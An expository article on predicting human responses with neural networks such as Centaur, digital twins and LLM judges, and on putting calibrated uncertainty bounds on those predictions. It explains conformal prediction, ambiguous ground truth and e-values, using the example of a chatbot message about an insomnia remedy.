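# Calibrated uncertainty bounds on neural predictions of human responses

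## Neural predictors of human responses and what a bound on them means

A neural predictor of human responses is a neural network that takes a description of a person and a situation and predicts what the person will say, choose or rate. Market researchers use such networks in place of survey panels, psychologists fit them to experiments, and AI companies use them to train and grade chatbots. The predictions are often wrong about individuals, so users need to know how wrong they can be. Conformal prediction, ensembles and Bayesian deep learning can each provide an error bound, which is a range of responses with a stated probability of containing the real one. If the bounds hold, they might support a safety claim about an AI system, of the form "the probability that this system harmfully influences a person is below p".

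For example, a chatbot might send someone a message about a false claim, such as that a certain herbal pill cures insomnia. The person then rates their belief in the claim from 0 to 100. A neural network predicts this rating in advance from the message and a description of the person. The response is the rating the person actually gives, and a rating above 80 can stand for the outcome a safety team wants to avoid.

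### The main kinds of predictor

The best-known general predictor is Centaur. Binz, Akata and colleagues (*Centaur*, 2024) built it by fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data) Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments with 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices. They left the original weights unchanged, trained a small set of added weights (0.15% of the total), and scored the network only on the words that recorded a human choice.

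On the 10% of participants held out of training, Centaur had an average negative log-likelihood of 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the untuned Llama and 0.56 for a collection of specialised cognitive models. This measure is minus the logarithm of the probability a model gave to the choice the person made, so lower is better. Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the cognitive models, so it still left a lot of human choice unpredicted. It scored best in all but one experiment and also did well on some tasks absent from its training.

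A digital twin is a language model set up to answer as one specific real person. Researchers usually put the person's earlier answers or an interview transcript into the prompt and instruct the model to imitate the person, rather than training it on that data.

Reward models and language-model judges are narrower predictors of human responses, since they usually predict what people think of a message rather than how it affects their beliefs. A reward model predicts which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer. Developers train it on recorded human comparisons, then train the chatbot to produce answers that it scores highly. To make a judge, developers instead prompt a general language model to grade an answer as a human rater would.

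Twins and judges mostly run on models trained to be assistants, which may be poorly suited to predicting human responses. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested models on experiments with 208,021 participants. The training that turns a language model into an assistant made it worse at predicting human responses in almost every comparison. The decline was small, about 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models, but in one model family it grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over successive generations.

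An explicit Bayesian model of the person reading about the herbal pill combines how likely the reader thinks the claim is with how much more likely the message would be if the claim were true than if it were false. A reader who starts at 50% and thinks the message is twice as likely if the claim is true should move to about 67%. A psychologist can inspect every step, for example by measuring the starting belief or checking whether two messages have the same effect in either order, and can discover that the model is wrong about people in some specific way. Neural predictors often predict better (Centaur outperformed prospect theory and several models of learning, among others), but they come with no stated mechanism to verify, so a psychologist can check only their record of errors.

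### How accurate the predictions are

For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants then answered a long-running survey of American attitudes, the General Social Survey, twice, two weeks apart. In the paper's 2026 revision, AI twins given each participant's interview and other survey answers picked that person's exact answer 72.8% of the time. Participants repeated their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time, so the twins reached about 92% of human self-consistency. In Olivier Toubia and colleagues' *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of 2,058 Americans who each answered more than 500 questions, the equivalent ratio is about 88%.

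These ratios make the twins look more accurate than they are, because a predictor that knows nothing about the individual already scores high. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 new preregistered studies with the Twin-2K-500 participants, covering 164 outcomes, including attitudes toward hiring algorithms and willingness to share an article. They measured accuracy as one minus the average gap between predicted and actual answers, with the gap expressed as a fraction of the response scale.

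| What the prediction rests on | Park and colleagues: exact match, General Social Survey | Peng and colleagues: closeness, new studies |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 62.9% |
| Nothing about the individual | 59.3% | 73.4% |
| Demographics only | 60.4% | 74.6% |
| Detailed personal record | 72.8% | 74.8% |

(In the second row, Park and colleagues always chose the sample's most common answer, while Peng and colleagues ran the language model with an empty profile.)

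On the belief scale, a closeness of 74.8% means an average error of about 25 points out of 100. Without any information about the person, the average error is about 27 points, so using more than 500 answers per person reduces it by less than two points.

For each outcome, Peng and colleagues also correlated the twins' answers with the humans' answers across participants, which tests whether people who score higher have twins that score higher. The average correlation was 0.197, roughly the same as that between height and intelligence. Personal detail helped on this measure, since twins given only demographics averaged 0.145. To show how correlation can improve without a gain in accuracy, Peng and colleagues describe two people who rate themselves 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. Demographic twins might answer 3 and 3, and full twins 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by one point, but only the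 full twins put the two people in the right order.

Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) report a better result in *Synthetic Personalities*. They built twins of 500 members of a German household panel and reached a correlation of 0.59, also measured across people. Their test questions came from the same panel as the answers in the prompt, whereas Peng and colleagues wrote new studies, which probably explains much of the difference. Predicting belief after a new chatbot message seems closer to Peng and colleagues' harder task.

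Responses in experiments, which compare how people react to different versions of a text, are harder still to predict. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) tested whether the twins predicted who would respond above or below the average for their condition in 12 experiments from the Twin-2K-500 data. The median correlation was 0.028. In the framing experiment, which changes the wording of a choice, the twins' average effect was fairly close to the human one (0.94 standard deviations against 0.76), but their responses gave almost no information about which people departed from the average.

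Averages can be wrong too. In Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), AI twins of real panel members missed the human result by an average of 12 percentage points across nearly 300 questions. Random errors about individuals would mostly cancel out over thousands of people, so errors this large mean that the twins are wrong in the same direction.

### Cognition or only behavior

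Binz and colleagues presented Centaur as "a foundation model of human cognition", and their evidence went beyond choice prediction. Centaur's uncertainty about a choice tracked how long people took to make it. Fine-tuning on choices alone brought the network's internal activity closer to human brain scans. In a task where people guess the moves of either humans or an artificial agent, Centaur guessed the humans' moves well and the agent's badly, as people do.

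Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, call this a category error. A theory of cognition proposes mechanisms that rule out some patterns of behavior. For example, no serious theory allows memories of events to become more available as time passes. Centaur would likely fit data showing that pattern as readily as real data, provided the data had some statistical regularity. On this view, Centaur is on the way to a "unified model of behavior *sans* cognition". Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, gave other language models a description of the two-step task, a standard test of how people learn from rewards, without fine-tuning them on it. Some fit human choices nearly as well as Centaur did, and the difference was not statistically significant. If systems with no claim to human-like processing fit human choices about as well, Centaur's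 fit is weak evidence that its own processing is human-like.

The critics seem right about mechanism, but this matters less for an error bound. Suppose a predictor's errors stayed within 40 points for 90% of the people on record, and the next person comes from the same population and reads the same kind of message. Then 40 points is a reasonable margin whether or not anything in the network resembles human thought. Conformal prediction sets its margin this way, using only recorded errors. The margin is small when the predictor is accurate, even if the predictor doesn't correctly explain the responses.

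An explanation could add a reason to trust the predictor where nobody has measured its errors. Centaur's history is a reason for caution in such cases. Peng and colleagues tried it as the model behind their twins, on questions far from its training data, and it did worse than a general-purpose GPT model. They suspect the older Llama base or the question format, among other causes, but a user would have found no warning of this in the published account of Centaur.

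### From a point to an interval

A safety claim is about the probability of a bad outcome, which a point prediction does not provide. Suppose the network predicts a rating of 60 for each of 1,000 readers, and the average rating does turn out to be 60. It could be that no one gave a rating above 80, or that 200 people did and lower ratings from others balanced them. The prediction is the same in both cases, so it cannot be used to tell whether ratings above 80 are rare.

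Counting how many of the predictions exceed 80 does not fix this. Twins' answers varied less than people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes that Peng and colleagues studied, so extreme responses tend to be missing. In Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026), between a tenth and a quarter of Americans said that phrases such as "honest" or "mentally sharp" describe President Trump "very well", but 0% of the twins did. These missing responses are the ones that matter most to anyone worried about the few readers who come away fully convinced.

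A prediction interval replaces the single number with a range, such as 35 to 85, fixed before the person answers. Coverage is the probability that the range contains the response. Write X for the person and message, Y for the rating, and L(X) and U(X) for the ends of the interval. A coverage guarantee then has the form

P( L(X) ≤ Y ≤ U(X) ) ≥ 1 − α

where α, the miscoverage rate, is the share of responses allowed to fall outside. With α = 0.1 the target coverage is 90%. The probability has to be over something. Averaged over all the people and situations in the population sampled, it is marginal coverage; for one person, situation or group, it is conditional coverage, which is much harder to get.

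Judging a bound requires knowing both its coverage and its width, because coverage alone is easy to achieve. The interval from 0 to 100, for example, covers every possible rating but rules out none, so statisticians call it vacuous.

A calibrated probability applies to an event rather than a range, such as "5% chance of a rating above 80". The network's probabilities are calibrated if, among all the cases given 5%, the event happens in 5%. Language models' probabilities are not automatically calibrated. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026) reports a test on predicting users' likes in Luxembourgish data. One untuned model was right 54% of the time, with an average confidence of 75% when it was right and 72% when it was wrong. Fine-tuning a smaller model cut the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency from 0.165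 to 0.009.

Calibrated probabilities can be as uninformative as a vacuous interval. If 30% of a population agrees with a statement, a forecaster who gives everyone a 30% chance of agreeing is calibrated but doesn't distinguish those who agree from those who don't. Park and colleagues also had their twins state a probability for each survey answer. The demographics-only twins were almost perfectly calibrated, but their probabilities were hardly more informative than the overall distribution of answers in the sample.

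The two guarantees also don't convert neatly into each other. Suppose intervals for 1,000 readers have exactly 90% coverage, so 100 ratings fall outside, and 500 of the intervals end at or below 80. As many as 20% of those 500 readers could rate the claim above 80, because all 100 misses could be high ratings from that group. Marginal coverage limits the total share of misses, but not how they are distributed among readers. A calibrated 10% probability of a rating above 80 for those same 500 readers would rule this out.

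### Two sources of uncertainty

An interval can be wide for two reasons. The first is that people's answers vary. The same reader might rate the insomnia claim 55 on one evening and 70 on another, even though nothing in the network's input distinguishes the two evenings. This variation is called aleatoric uncertainty, and more training data would not remove it. Park and colleagues use their two-week retest as a benchmark for it. People changed about one answer in five, so a predictor can hardly be expected to match their original answers more often than they did themselves.

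The other reason is epistemic uncertainty, which is the predictor's own ignorance and which more data could reduce. Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and 'timely and topical' questions* (2026) gives an example. Real approval of President Trump was 37% in January 2026 and 34% in April, but the twins put it at 46% both times, close to its level at the start of the term. The public had a definite opinion that others had measured, and more recent data could have brought the estimate closer to it.

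The line between the two depends on the predictor's inputs. A network given only age, sex, race and party cannot distinguish two people with the same demographics, so any difference between their answers is noise to it. Park and colleagues trained a model on other participants' answers to the same questions it had to predict. Given only demographics for each new person, it reached 62.2%. A model trained the same way, with interviews and survey answers added, reached 75.2%.

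## Marginal coverage from conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a predictor's errors on people outside its training data to put an interval around its next prediction. It works with any neural network and assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution of ratings. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed the framework. *Design-based conformal prediction* (Wieczorek, 2023) gives the example of the Washington Post's 2020 election tracker, which used it to update intervals for each party's vote as districts reported results.

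The guarantee does rest on one assumption about the people, which is exchangeability.

### Exchangeability

Write Z₁, …, Zₙ for the calibration cases and Zₙ₊₁ for the new case. Each Z consists of a person, the message they read and the rating they gave. The cases are exchangeable if, for every reordering σ of the numbers 1 to n + 1,

(Z₁, …, Zₙ₊₁) has the same joint distribution as (Z_σ(1), …, Z_σ(n+1)).

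Put less formally, if someone shuffled all n + 1 completed cases, nothing in them would help anyone guess which one was new.

Independent draws from a single population are exchangeable, but cases can also be exchangeable without being independent. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives an example that can be restated for two readers of the herbal pill message. Suppose both end up convinced with probability 1/8, neither with probability 1/8, only the first with probability 3/8, and only the second with probability 3/8. Knowing one reader's outcome helps to predict the other's, so the outcomes are not independent, but they are exchangeable because swapping the two readers changes none of these probabilities.

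A simple random sample of people from the population of interest gives exchangeability by design. Exchangeability can fail under other designs. If 33 people each rate three messages, the 99 ratings come in groups of three that resemble each other, and a new person's rating belongs to none of the groups. A researcher can avoid this by using one rating per person, or can use a version of the method built for grouped samples. Exchangeability also fails if people recruited through last year's survey panel differ from this year's chatbot users.

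### Split conformal prediction

The original form of conformal prediction refits the model for every response the new person might give, which is impractical for a large network. Split conformal prediction avoids this refitting by dividing the recorded responses into two parts. It has four steps.

1. Train the network on one part, then leave it unchanged.
2. Have it predict the responses of the n people in the other part, the calibration set. Give each person a nonconformity score, such as the absolute error |rating − prediction|.
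3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the k-th, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score q.
4. For a new person, output the interval from prediction − q to prediction + q.

With 99 calibration people and α = 0.1, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the 90th smallest error sets the interval's half-width. Suppose that error is 40 points on the 100-point belief scale. A reader with a predicted rating of 60 gets the interval 20 to 100, and one with a predicted rating of 30 gets 0 to 70, after trimming at the end of the scale. Only the second interval excludes a rating above 80.

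The people used for calibration have to be kept out of the training data because a network usually fits its training cases better than new ones, so errors on those cases would make q too small. This is a hazard for digital twins built on commercial language models, which may have been trained on published datasets.

If the calibration set is too small for the coverage target, the interval has to be the whole scale. With eight people and α = 0.1, for example, k is 9, but there are only eight errors. Avoiding this requires at least (1 − α)/α people, which is 9 for 90% coverage and 999 for 99.9%. With 999 people and a 99.9% target, the largest calibration error sets the interval width for everyone. This matters for safety claims, where the tolerable probability of harm is likely to be much smaller than 10%.

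### Why the coverage holds

The new person's rating would add a 100th error to the 99 calibration errors. The network is fixed and every error is computed in the same way, so the 100 errors are exchangeable too. If there are no ties, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100.

The rating falls inside the interval exactly when the new error is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration error. That happens exactly when the new error ranks 90th or lower among all 100. (If it ranks 91st or higher, at least 90 calibration errors are smaller than it.) The probability is therefore 90/100. In general it is k/(n + 1), and because k rounds up,

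1 − α ≤ P(Yₙ₊₁ lies in the interval) < 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

The formula uses n + 1 rather than n because it counts the new person along with the n calibration people. With 20 calibration people, the 18th smallest error covers 90% of those 20, but it would cover a new person with probability only 18/21, or 86%. The formula gives the 19th smallest error instead, which raises that probability to 19/21, or just over 90%.

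When scores are tied, the lower limit on coverage still holds, but coverage can exceed the upper limit. Ties are common with human ratings. For example, *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) scores a language-model judge by the gap between its rating from 1 to 5 and the rounded average human rating, so every score is a whole number from 0 to 4. If 85% of the gaps are 0 or 1 and 97% are 2 or less, no margin gives exactly 90% coverage. A 90% target then requires a margin of 2, which gives 97%.

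### How coverage varies between calibration sets

The 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new people. A safety team collects one calibration set and then uses the same q for every later user. If the 99 people in that set happened to be unusually easy to predict, q will be too small and coverage for later users will fall below 90%.

*Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques, 2023) derives exactly how much coverage varies between calibration sets. For exchangeable cases without ties, the long-run coverage from one calibration set follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution for any network and any population. With n = 99 people and α = 0.1, this is Beta(90, 10), with a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of about 0.03. About 46% of such calibration sets give coverage below 90%, and about 6% below 85%.

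Coverage varies less with more calibration people, but the variation shrinks slowly. Marques calculates that a 95% chance of coverage within five percentage points of 90% requires 128 people, and the same chance of coverage within one point requires 3,448.

A team that can't recruit thousands of people can instead use a larger error from its sorted list. Using the 95th smallest of 99 errors changes the distribution of coverage to Beta(95, 5), and the chance that coverage is below 90% drops to about 2.5%, but the interval is wider. This guarantee seems better for a claim about one deployed system, because all its users depend on the same calibration set.

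### Intervals whose width varies

When the score is the absolute error, every prediction gets the same margin, even if some people are easier to predict than others. A pharmacist may reliably dismiss the herbal pill, while someone who has tried many insomnia remedies could give almost any rating. A 40-point margin is then too wide for the pharmacist and perhaps too narrow for the other person.

*Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Romano, Patterson and Candès, 2019) addresses this by training the network to predict two percentiles of a person's likely rating, such as the 5th and the 95th, instead of a single number. Training penalizes errors in one direction more than the other. For the 95th percentile, the penalty is 9.5 for a prediction 10 points below the actual rating and only 0.5 for one 10 points above it, so the network learns to predict a value that ratings rarely exceed. The two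 percentiles form a first interval, but its coverage is not guaranteed, and Romano and colleagues found that such intervals from neural networks can cover far less than intended.

Calibration then corrects the first interval. If its ends are L(x) and U(x), the nonconformity score is

s(x, y) = max( L(x) − y, y − U(x) ).

The score is positive when the rating falls outside the interval and negative when it falls inside. Suppose the network predicts 10 to 30 for the pharmacist and 30 to 90 for the other reader. If the pharmacist's actual rating is 35, the score is 5. If the other reader's is 80, the score is −10, because 80 is 10 points inside the nearer end. The method sorts these scores, takes the k-th as before, and moves both ends of every interval outward by that amount. A value of 6 would turn the two intervals into 4 to 36 and 24 to 96. A negative value would shrink them. The same rank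 argument applies because it doesn't depend on which score the method uses.

In a simulation with uneven noise, Romano and colleagues obtained intervals with an average length of 1.99, compared with 2.91 for the fixed-width method, at about 91% coverage for both. This gain depends on the network having learned whose responses are hard to predict. If it hasn't, the widths vary without reflecting that difficulty, but the marginal coverage still holds.

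Romano and colleagues also describe a version that calibrates the two ends of the interval separately, which is useful when high ratings are the main concern. Unlike an ordinary 90% interval, it sets a separate limit on how often ratings fall above the upper end. A team that cares only about ratings above 80 could drop the lower end and allow the full 10% of misses at the top.

For a network that predicts choices, such as Centaur, conformal prediction outputs a set of options instead of an interval. The score is the negative of the probability the network assigned to the option the person chose, and the set contains every option whose probability reaches the calibrated threshold.

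### Intervals for human ratings

In *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) report the most extensive test on human ratings. They had three language models grade texts from 1 to 5 and recorded the probability each model gave to each grade. Nine conformal methods then turned those probabilities into 90% intervals for the human rating. The two largest datasets were SummEval, with 1,600 summaries, and DialSumm, with 1,400 dialogue summaries. For both, the target was the average of three people's ratings, which is easier to predict than any one person's. Four smaller datasets from the ROSCOE collection have about 200 reasoning texts each. Sheng and colleagues used half of each dataset for calibration and half for testing, and averaged the results over 30 random splits.

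The table gives the average interval width and, in brackets, the coverage for four of the methods with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The scale runs from 1 to 5, so an interval spanning all of it is 4 points wide.

| Method | SummEval, coherence (800 calibration cases) | ROSCOE, CosmosQA (about 100) | ROSCOE, e-SNLI (about 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformalized quantile regression | 2.87 (93%) | 3.53 (95%) | 3.04 (97%) |
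| The same, with the ends calibrated separately | 2.91 (94%) | 3.90 (99%) | 2.87 (97%) |
| R2CCP | 2.62 (90%) | 2.96 (86%) | 1.75 (84%) |
| Conditional histogram regression | 2.41 (83%) | 2.54 (73%) | 1.36 (72%) |

(R2CCP and conditional histogram regression both estimate how likely each part of the scale is, then build an interval from the likelier parts.)

The intervals that reached 90% coverage on the ROSCOE data were mostly about 2.9 to 3.9 points wide, so they ruled out few possible ratings. The method with the narrowest intervals covered only 69% to 79% across the four ROSCOE datasets with this judge. Some other ratings were much easier to bound. For the factual consistency of SummEval summaries, R2CCP reached 91% coverage with an average width of 0.69.

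Part of the width comes from disagreement between the human raters. Sheng and colleagues tested this by picking one of the three human ratings at random and using it to predict the average of all three. For coherence, this gave a width of 2.00 with 96% coverage, compared with 2.65 and 90% for R2CCP with GPT-4o mini as the judge on the same split. The interval from the single human rating was still half as wide as the scale, even though that rating had the advantage of making up a third of the target.

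*VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) reports a similar test on judges that grade responses to images, with comparable interval widths. Of the eight methods tested, R2CCP best balanced coverage and width, with 90.0% coverage and an average width of 3.05 points.

### Why some intervals fell short

Coverage of 73% appears to contradict the proof. Sheng and colleagues suggest that the ROSCOE datasets were too small for good calibration, but this can't be the main explanation. Randomly splitting a fixed set of cases makes the calibration and test cases exchangeable, so the average coverage over many splits should be at least 90% whether there are 100 calibration cases or 800. A small calibration set makes coverage vary more between splits, but chance could move the average of 30 splits by only a point or two. Conditional histogram regression also fell short of 90% on SummEval coherence,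 where it had 800 cases.

A more likely cause is that some methods used the same data for training and calibration. Each method has to fit a model that converts the judge's probabilities into a range of human ratings. Sheng and colleagues describe a calibration half and a test half, but no third portion for fitting this model. If the model was fitted and calibrated on the same cases, its errors on them would be too small and the intervals too narrow. This would also explain why R2CCP's average coverage rose towards 90% as they enlarged the calibration set, because overfitting lessens with more data. Correct split conformal prediction has average coverage of at least 90% whatever the size of the calibration set.

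Sheng and colleagues also noticed that many of the missed ratings lay just outside an interval, as when an interval ending at 4.9 misses a rating of 5. Moving the ends to the nearest permitted rating raised the coverage of conditional histogram regression on CosmosQA from 73% to 82%, with almost no change in average width. This adjustment makes sense for whole-number ratings, but near misses don't explain the shortfall either. They count as misses during calibration too, so a correct calibration step would already have widened the intervals to include enough of them.

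### Combining several judges

Combining several judges might narrow the wide intervals that a single judge gives. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (Liu, 2026) separately averages the lower and upper ends of the intervals from the same three language models, giving more weight to judges that have been more reliable. A final calibration step on a further 10% of the data then adjusts the combined interval.

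Averaging the endpoints can't narrow the intervals by itself, because the width of the averaged interval is the average of the three widths. Any narrowing has to come from the final calibration step, which could shrink the combined interval if that interval covered more than 90% of ratings.

In Liu's results, combining the judges did not really narrow the intervals. For conditional histogram regression on CosmosQA, the three judges' intervals were 2.54, 2.66 and 2.44 points wide, and the combined interval was 2.54. Its coverage was 74.0%, close to the average of the three judges' coverage. The other results are much the same. The method therefore needs three judges instead of one, plus extra human ratings for the final calibration, and performs roughly as well as an average judge. It does protect a user from picking the worst of the three.

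Combined coverage fell as low as 53% with one of the nine conformal methods, although Liu proves that it should be at least 90%. The proof is the standard rank argument, which applies even when the intervals going into the final step are poor, so correct calibration at that step should have fixed them. Liu's single-judge figures also match those of Sheng and colleagues to the second decimal, even though Liu describes using 40% of the data for calibration instead of 50%. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the method would perform if run as described.

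### Valid but uninformative intervals

The rank argument doesn't require the network to be accurate. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that the coverage guarantee holds even for a model that fits the data extremely badly, but the intervals become large. Suppose a network predicts 50 for every reader of the herbal pill message, and 20% of readers give a rating of 0 or 100. Among 99 calibration people, at least ten will usually have an error of 50. In that case the 90th smallest error is 50, and everyone gets the interval 0 to 100, which is valid but uninformative because it includes every possible rating.

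A procedure can reach exactly 90% marginal coverage without using any information about the person or the message. It outputs the whole scale with probability 0.9 and an empty interval otherwise. A reader who saw only the coverage figures could not distinguish this procedure from a good predictor.

Sheng and colleagues suggest treating wide intervals as a warning that a person should review the case, which works if harder cases actually get wider intervals. For a safety claim, though, the team needs intervals that exclude the bad outcome. With a 40-point margin, only readers with a predicted rating of 40 or less get an interval that stays at or below 80. If the network predicts 60 for most readers, the bound is valid, but the team still can't rule out high belief for most of them.

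Recruiting more people for calibration would not narrow the intervals much. The coverage would be steadier, but q would still settle at the 90th percentile of the network's errors, however large those are. Narrower intervals require smaller errors or a network that better estimates which people are hard to predict. Smaller errors may be hard to achieve, given how little detailed personal records helped Peng and colleagues' twins.

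## Which response the bound covers

An interval for "the response" might cover any of at least five things. A split conformal interval covers the kind of response that its calibration set records. If the set holds one rating per person, the interval covers one person's rating. If it holds panel averages, as SummEval does, the interval covers a panel average and may miss most of the panelists' individual ratings.

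| What the interval covers | Example | What calibration requires |
|---|---|---|
| A single recorded answer | The rating a reader gives the insomnia claim tonight | One rating from each reader |
| A person's average answer | The same reader's average over many evenings | Many ratings from each reader |
| The average of several raters | The average of three people's scores for one summary | A panel of the same size for every summary |
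| A population average | The average rating among all adults who read the message | Large surveys on many similar questions |
| The belief behind the answer | How likely the reader really thinks it is that the pill works | A measure of belief that doesn't depend on what the reader reports |

### Three raters who disagree

Suppose three people rate a summary's coherence on a scale from 1 to 5 and give it 1, 3 and 5. The interval from 2 to 4 contains their average, 3, but only one of the three ratings.

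Suppose raters score summaries from 1 to 5, every panel splits evenly among scores of 1, 3 and 5, and the network always predicts 3. A team that calibrates on panel averages finds no error, so its interval is the single value 3. That interval covers every average but only a third of the raters, and calibrating on more panel averages would not reveal the gap. If the team instead calibrates on one randomly chosen rater per summary, about two thirds of the errors are 2 points, and the 90% interval runs from 1 to 5.

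An interval that covers single answers isn't guaranteed to cover their average either. A reader might rate the insomnia claim 0 on nine evenings out of ten and 100 on the tenth, after a bad night. The interval 0 to 5 contains 90% of this reader's answers but not the average, which is 10.

For a claim about harm, single answers usually matter more, because an average can hide the few readers who end up fully convinced.

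### Ambiguous ground truth

A case has an ambiguous ground truth when raters disagree about it and more raters would not settle it. Keeping only the label that most raters chose, as many datasets do, hides this disagreement. In *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023) measured how this affects coverage. Their main data were photographs of skin conditions, with 1,949 test cases and 419 possible conditions. For each case, several dermatologists ranked the conditions they thought plausible, and a formula turned these rankings into a probability for each condition.

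Stutz and colleagues first calibrated on the most probable condition alone, with a coverage target of 73%. The resulting sets contained only 62% of the dermatologists' probability on average. A set could leave out melanoma even when some dermatologists had listed it.

Their remedy, Monte Carlo conformal prediction, has four steps.

1. For each calibration case, turn the raters' labels into probabilities. Ratings of 1, 3 and 5 get a third each.
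2. Draw m labels at random from those probabilities.
3. Compute a nonconformity score for each drawn label, which gives m scores per case.
4. Pool all the scores, take the threshold from the pool, and include every answer whose score is within it.

With ten draws per case, average coverage of the dermatologists' opinions reached 73%. The sets grew from 2.66 conditions to 4.57 on average.

The guarantee is for one label drawn at random from the raters' opinions on a randomly chosen case. Coverage is marginal, so a prediction set can leave out a minority view on a contested case.

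*Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Caprio, Stutz and colleagues, 2024) covers the raters' whole distribution of labels instead. For the three raters, the region would have to contain the split of a third each on 1, 3 and 5. The guarantee assumes that the same annotators label the calibration cases and the new case. That assumption fails when developers calibrate a chatbot on paid raters, because its users are different people.

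### Why averaging p-values weakens the guarantee

With one draw per case, the Monte Carlo method is ordinary split conformal prediction and guarantees coverage of 1 − α. The actual coverage depends on which labels were drawn, and drawing more per case makes it vary less. But with several draws per case, the calibration labels come in groups, so they are no longer exchangeable with the new case and the rank argument behind the guarantee fails.

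Stutz and colleagues recover a weaker guarantee using p-values. A p-value is a nonnegative random number P that satisfies

P( P ≤ α ) ≤ α for every α between 0 and 1.

In conformal prediction, the p-value of a candidate answer is one plus the number of calibration cases with scores at least as large as the candidate's, all divided by n + 1. The prediction set contains every answer with a p-value above α. This is the earlier sorting rule in another form. With 99 calibration people and α = 0.1, an answer stays in the set if 10 or more of them have scores at least as large as its own.

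Each round of label draws gives a valid p-value for the true answer, and pooling the scores amounts to averaging these p-values. But the average may not be a valid p-value. Suppose the first p-value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the second equals 0.2 minus the first when the first is below 0.2 and equals the first otherwise. The second is then also uniformly distributed, so both are valid. However, their average is exactly 0.1 whenever the first is below 0.2, which happens 20% of the time. A method that excludes answers with an average of 0.1 or less would therefore exclude the true answer 20% of the time instead of the intended 10%.

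Ludger Rüschendorf proved in 1982 that twice an average of p-values is always a valid p-value. Averaging can therefore at most double the error rate, so the Monte Carlo method guarantees coverage of at least 1 − 2α, or 80% when α = 0.1.

In experiments its coverage stays close to 1 − α. This is probably because the p-values share calibration cases and tend to rise and fall together, unlike those in the example, but nobody has proved this. Stutz and colleagues also describe a version that uses part of the calibration data to estimate how the averaged p-value is distributed. It guarantees coverage of at least (1 − α)(1 − δ), where δ is a small allowance for error in that estimate.

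### How e-values restore it

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction*, get back to 1 − α by replacing p-values with e-values. An e-value is a nonnegative random number E with an expected value of at most 1. Large e-values are therefore rare. By Markov's inequality,

P( E ≥ 1/α ) ≤ α.

Gauthier and colleagues use the new case's score divided by the average score of all n + 1 cases:

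E = Sₙ₊₁ / [ (S₁ + … + Sₙ₊₁) / (n + 1) ].

If each of the n + 1 scores is divided by their average, the ratios add up to n + 1. Because the scores are exchangeable, the ratios all have the same expected value, which must be 1. The prediction set contains every answer for which E is below 1/α.

An average of e-values is still an e-value, because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values, even when the values depend on one another. Averaging the e-values from several draws per case therefore gives coverage of at least 1 − α.

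This method gives wider sets than ranking the errors does. With α = 0.1, it excludes an answer only if the answer's score is at least ten times the average, which includes that score. Suppose 99 calibration people have an average error of 25 points on the belief scale, about what Peng and colleagues' twins would have. The method would then exclude an answer only if its error reached 275 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale, so everyone gets the interval 0 to 100. If the errors were bell-shaped, scoring by the fourth power of the error would lower that threshold to about 75 points, and ranking the errors would lower it to about 52.

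Gauthier and colleagues tested both methods on 857 images that human annotators had labelled inconsistently. With a target of 70%, the e-value sets covered about 90% and the p-value sets about 70%. A team that needs proven coverage of 70% could also use p-values with α = 0.15, which Gauthier and colleagues expect to give about 85% coverage in practice. For human ratings, halving α seems the better choice, since the proven guarantee is the same and the e-value sets are at least as wide.

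### A population average

Simulated answers cost little to generate, so a researcher can collect thousands and compute a very narrow confidence interval for their average. Suppose 40% of real people would agree with a statement, but 60% of a language model's simulated people do. As the number of simulated answers grows, the interval narrows around 60% and eventually excludes the real figure of 40%.

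Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, address this by limiting the number of simulated answers. They start with questions that real people have already answered and have the model simulate many answers to each. For every sample size k, they build an interval from the first k simulated answers and count how often it misses the real sample's average. They then choose the largest k such that the miss rate is at most α/2 at k and at every smaller sample size. For a new question, they build the interval from that number of simulated answers.

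The limit is α/2 because the real sample's average is only an estimate of the population's. When an interval lies entirely above the population average, for example, the sample average falls below the population average only about half the time. The observed miss rate could therefore be as low as half the true rate.

With m calibration questions drawn from the same source as the new one, coverage is at least about 1 − α − √(2/m). For a 95% target and 231 questions, the guaranteed coverage is only about 86%.

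Huang and colleagues tested eight language models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5 mini, on 385 opinion questions with about 1.5 million answers from American survey panels, and on 412 mathematics questions answered by school students. They chose k on 60% of the questions, tested it on the rest, and repeated this over 100 random splits. The miss rates were close to or below their targets.

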